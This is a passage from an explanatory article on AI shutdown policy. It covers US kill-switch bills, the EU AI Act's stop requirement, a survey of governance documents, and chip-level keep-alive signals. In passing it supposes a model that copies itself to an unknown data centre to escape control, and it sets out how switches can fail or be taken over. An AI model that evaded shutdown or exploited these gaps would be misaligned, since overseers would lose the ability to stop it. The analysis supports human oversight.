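Several other bills before the same Congress deal with dangerous AI. One of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on September 15, concerns agents more directly than Lieu's bill. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the act would have the US standards institute, NIST, develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. Its sponsor Josh Gottheimer complains that nobody can see the agents running in US networks or verify who built them. Standards for identifying agents could help an observer find orphaned ones, but standards alone don't give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

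The Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has an aim closer to that of Lieu's bill. In September, Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but the attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Tom Kean Jr, also a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two further proposals, a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley and a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would try to prevent a dangerous system from existing, whereas Lieu's bill deals with one that is already running. In mid-September, no vote was expected soon on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders proposals.

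Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". This is a requirement for the system's design, while the US bill mainly creates a power to give orders. Article 14 doesn't require an independent observer either.

The reference to a safe state is valuable because a stop that leaves customers' addresses split between two tables would not meaningfully satisfy it. But Perez objects that such provisions rarely settle who has the authority to order a stop and when, how to recognise a safe state, or who is responsible for the result if nobody acts in time.

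Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Perez mainly argues that these provisions are written for a single machine with a single switch, while several organisations share control of an agent. Provider A controls the model, the company controls the credentials, and a cloud provider may control the machine that runs the script. If one of them stops its part, the other parts can keep running.

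Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agentic system at every point where somebody could halt it. Governments would also get emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators would get an enforceable right to the evidence they need. That right could give regulators and evaluators access to the reasoning traces that providers now withhold, but it would not give a customer's own observer access. Perez also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, because Perez considers failures normal in such complex systems.

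Requiring a shutdown switch at every point would have helped with the address script, but it would also let more people stop the agents by mistake, and an intruder could interrupt them by taking over just one switch. Rules about who may use each switch would matter as much as the requirement to build it.

### Switches inside the chips

The usual ways of stopping a model work only if somebody knows where it is running. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley suggested to Hall that every data centre chip could require a keep-alive signal from the authorities, perhaps once a minute. The authorities could then stop a model that had copied itself to an unknown data centre by ending the signal, without having to find the model. Older chips without this feature could keep running.

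False halts would be a serious problem. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 144 million signals a day. If the network lost one in a million at random and each loss halted a chip, 144 chips would halt wrongly every day. Halting a chip only after it missed several signals in a row would prevent most of these errors. But if the authority that sends the signals failed, every chip could still halt at once. An intruder who took over the authority could also halt them all.

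Other experts Hall interviewed are sceptical of relying on any single switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers a set of measures that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks they will fail unless companies decide in advance how to respond. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considers one switch too simple for so many connected technologies. Vermeer calls a global stop almost impossible, but thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. Nitzberg acknowledges that people would still have to decide when to cut the signal, possibly before they had all the facts.

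A chip-level switch is also a crude way to stop a particular agent, because the chips that run the deployer's model serve many other customers at the same time. Cutting the chips' signal would stop those customers' work as well, and it would stop the observer if it ran in the same data centre.
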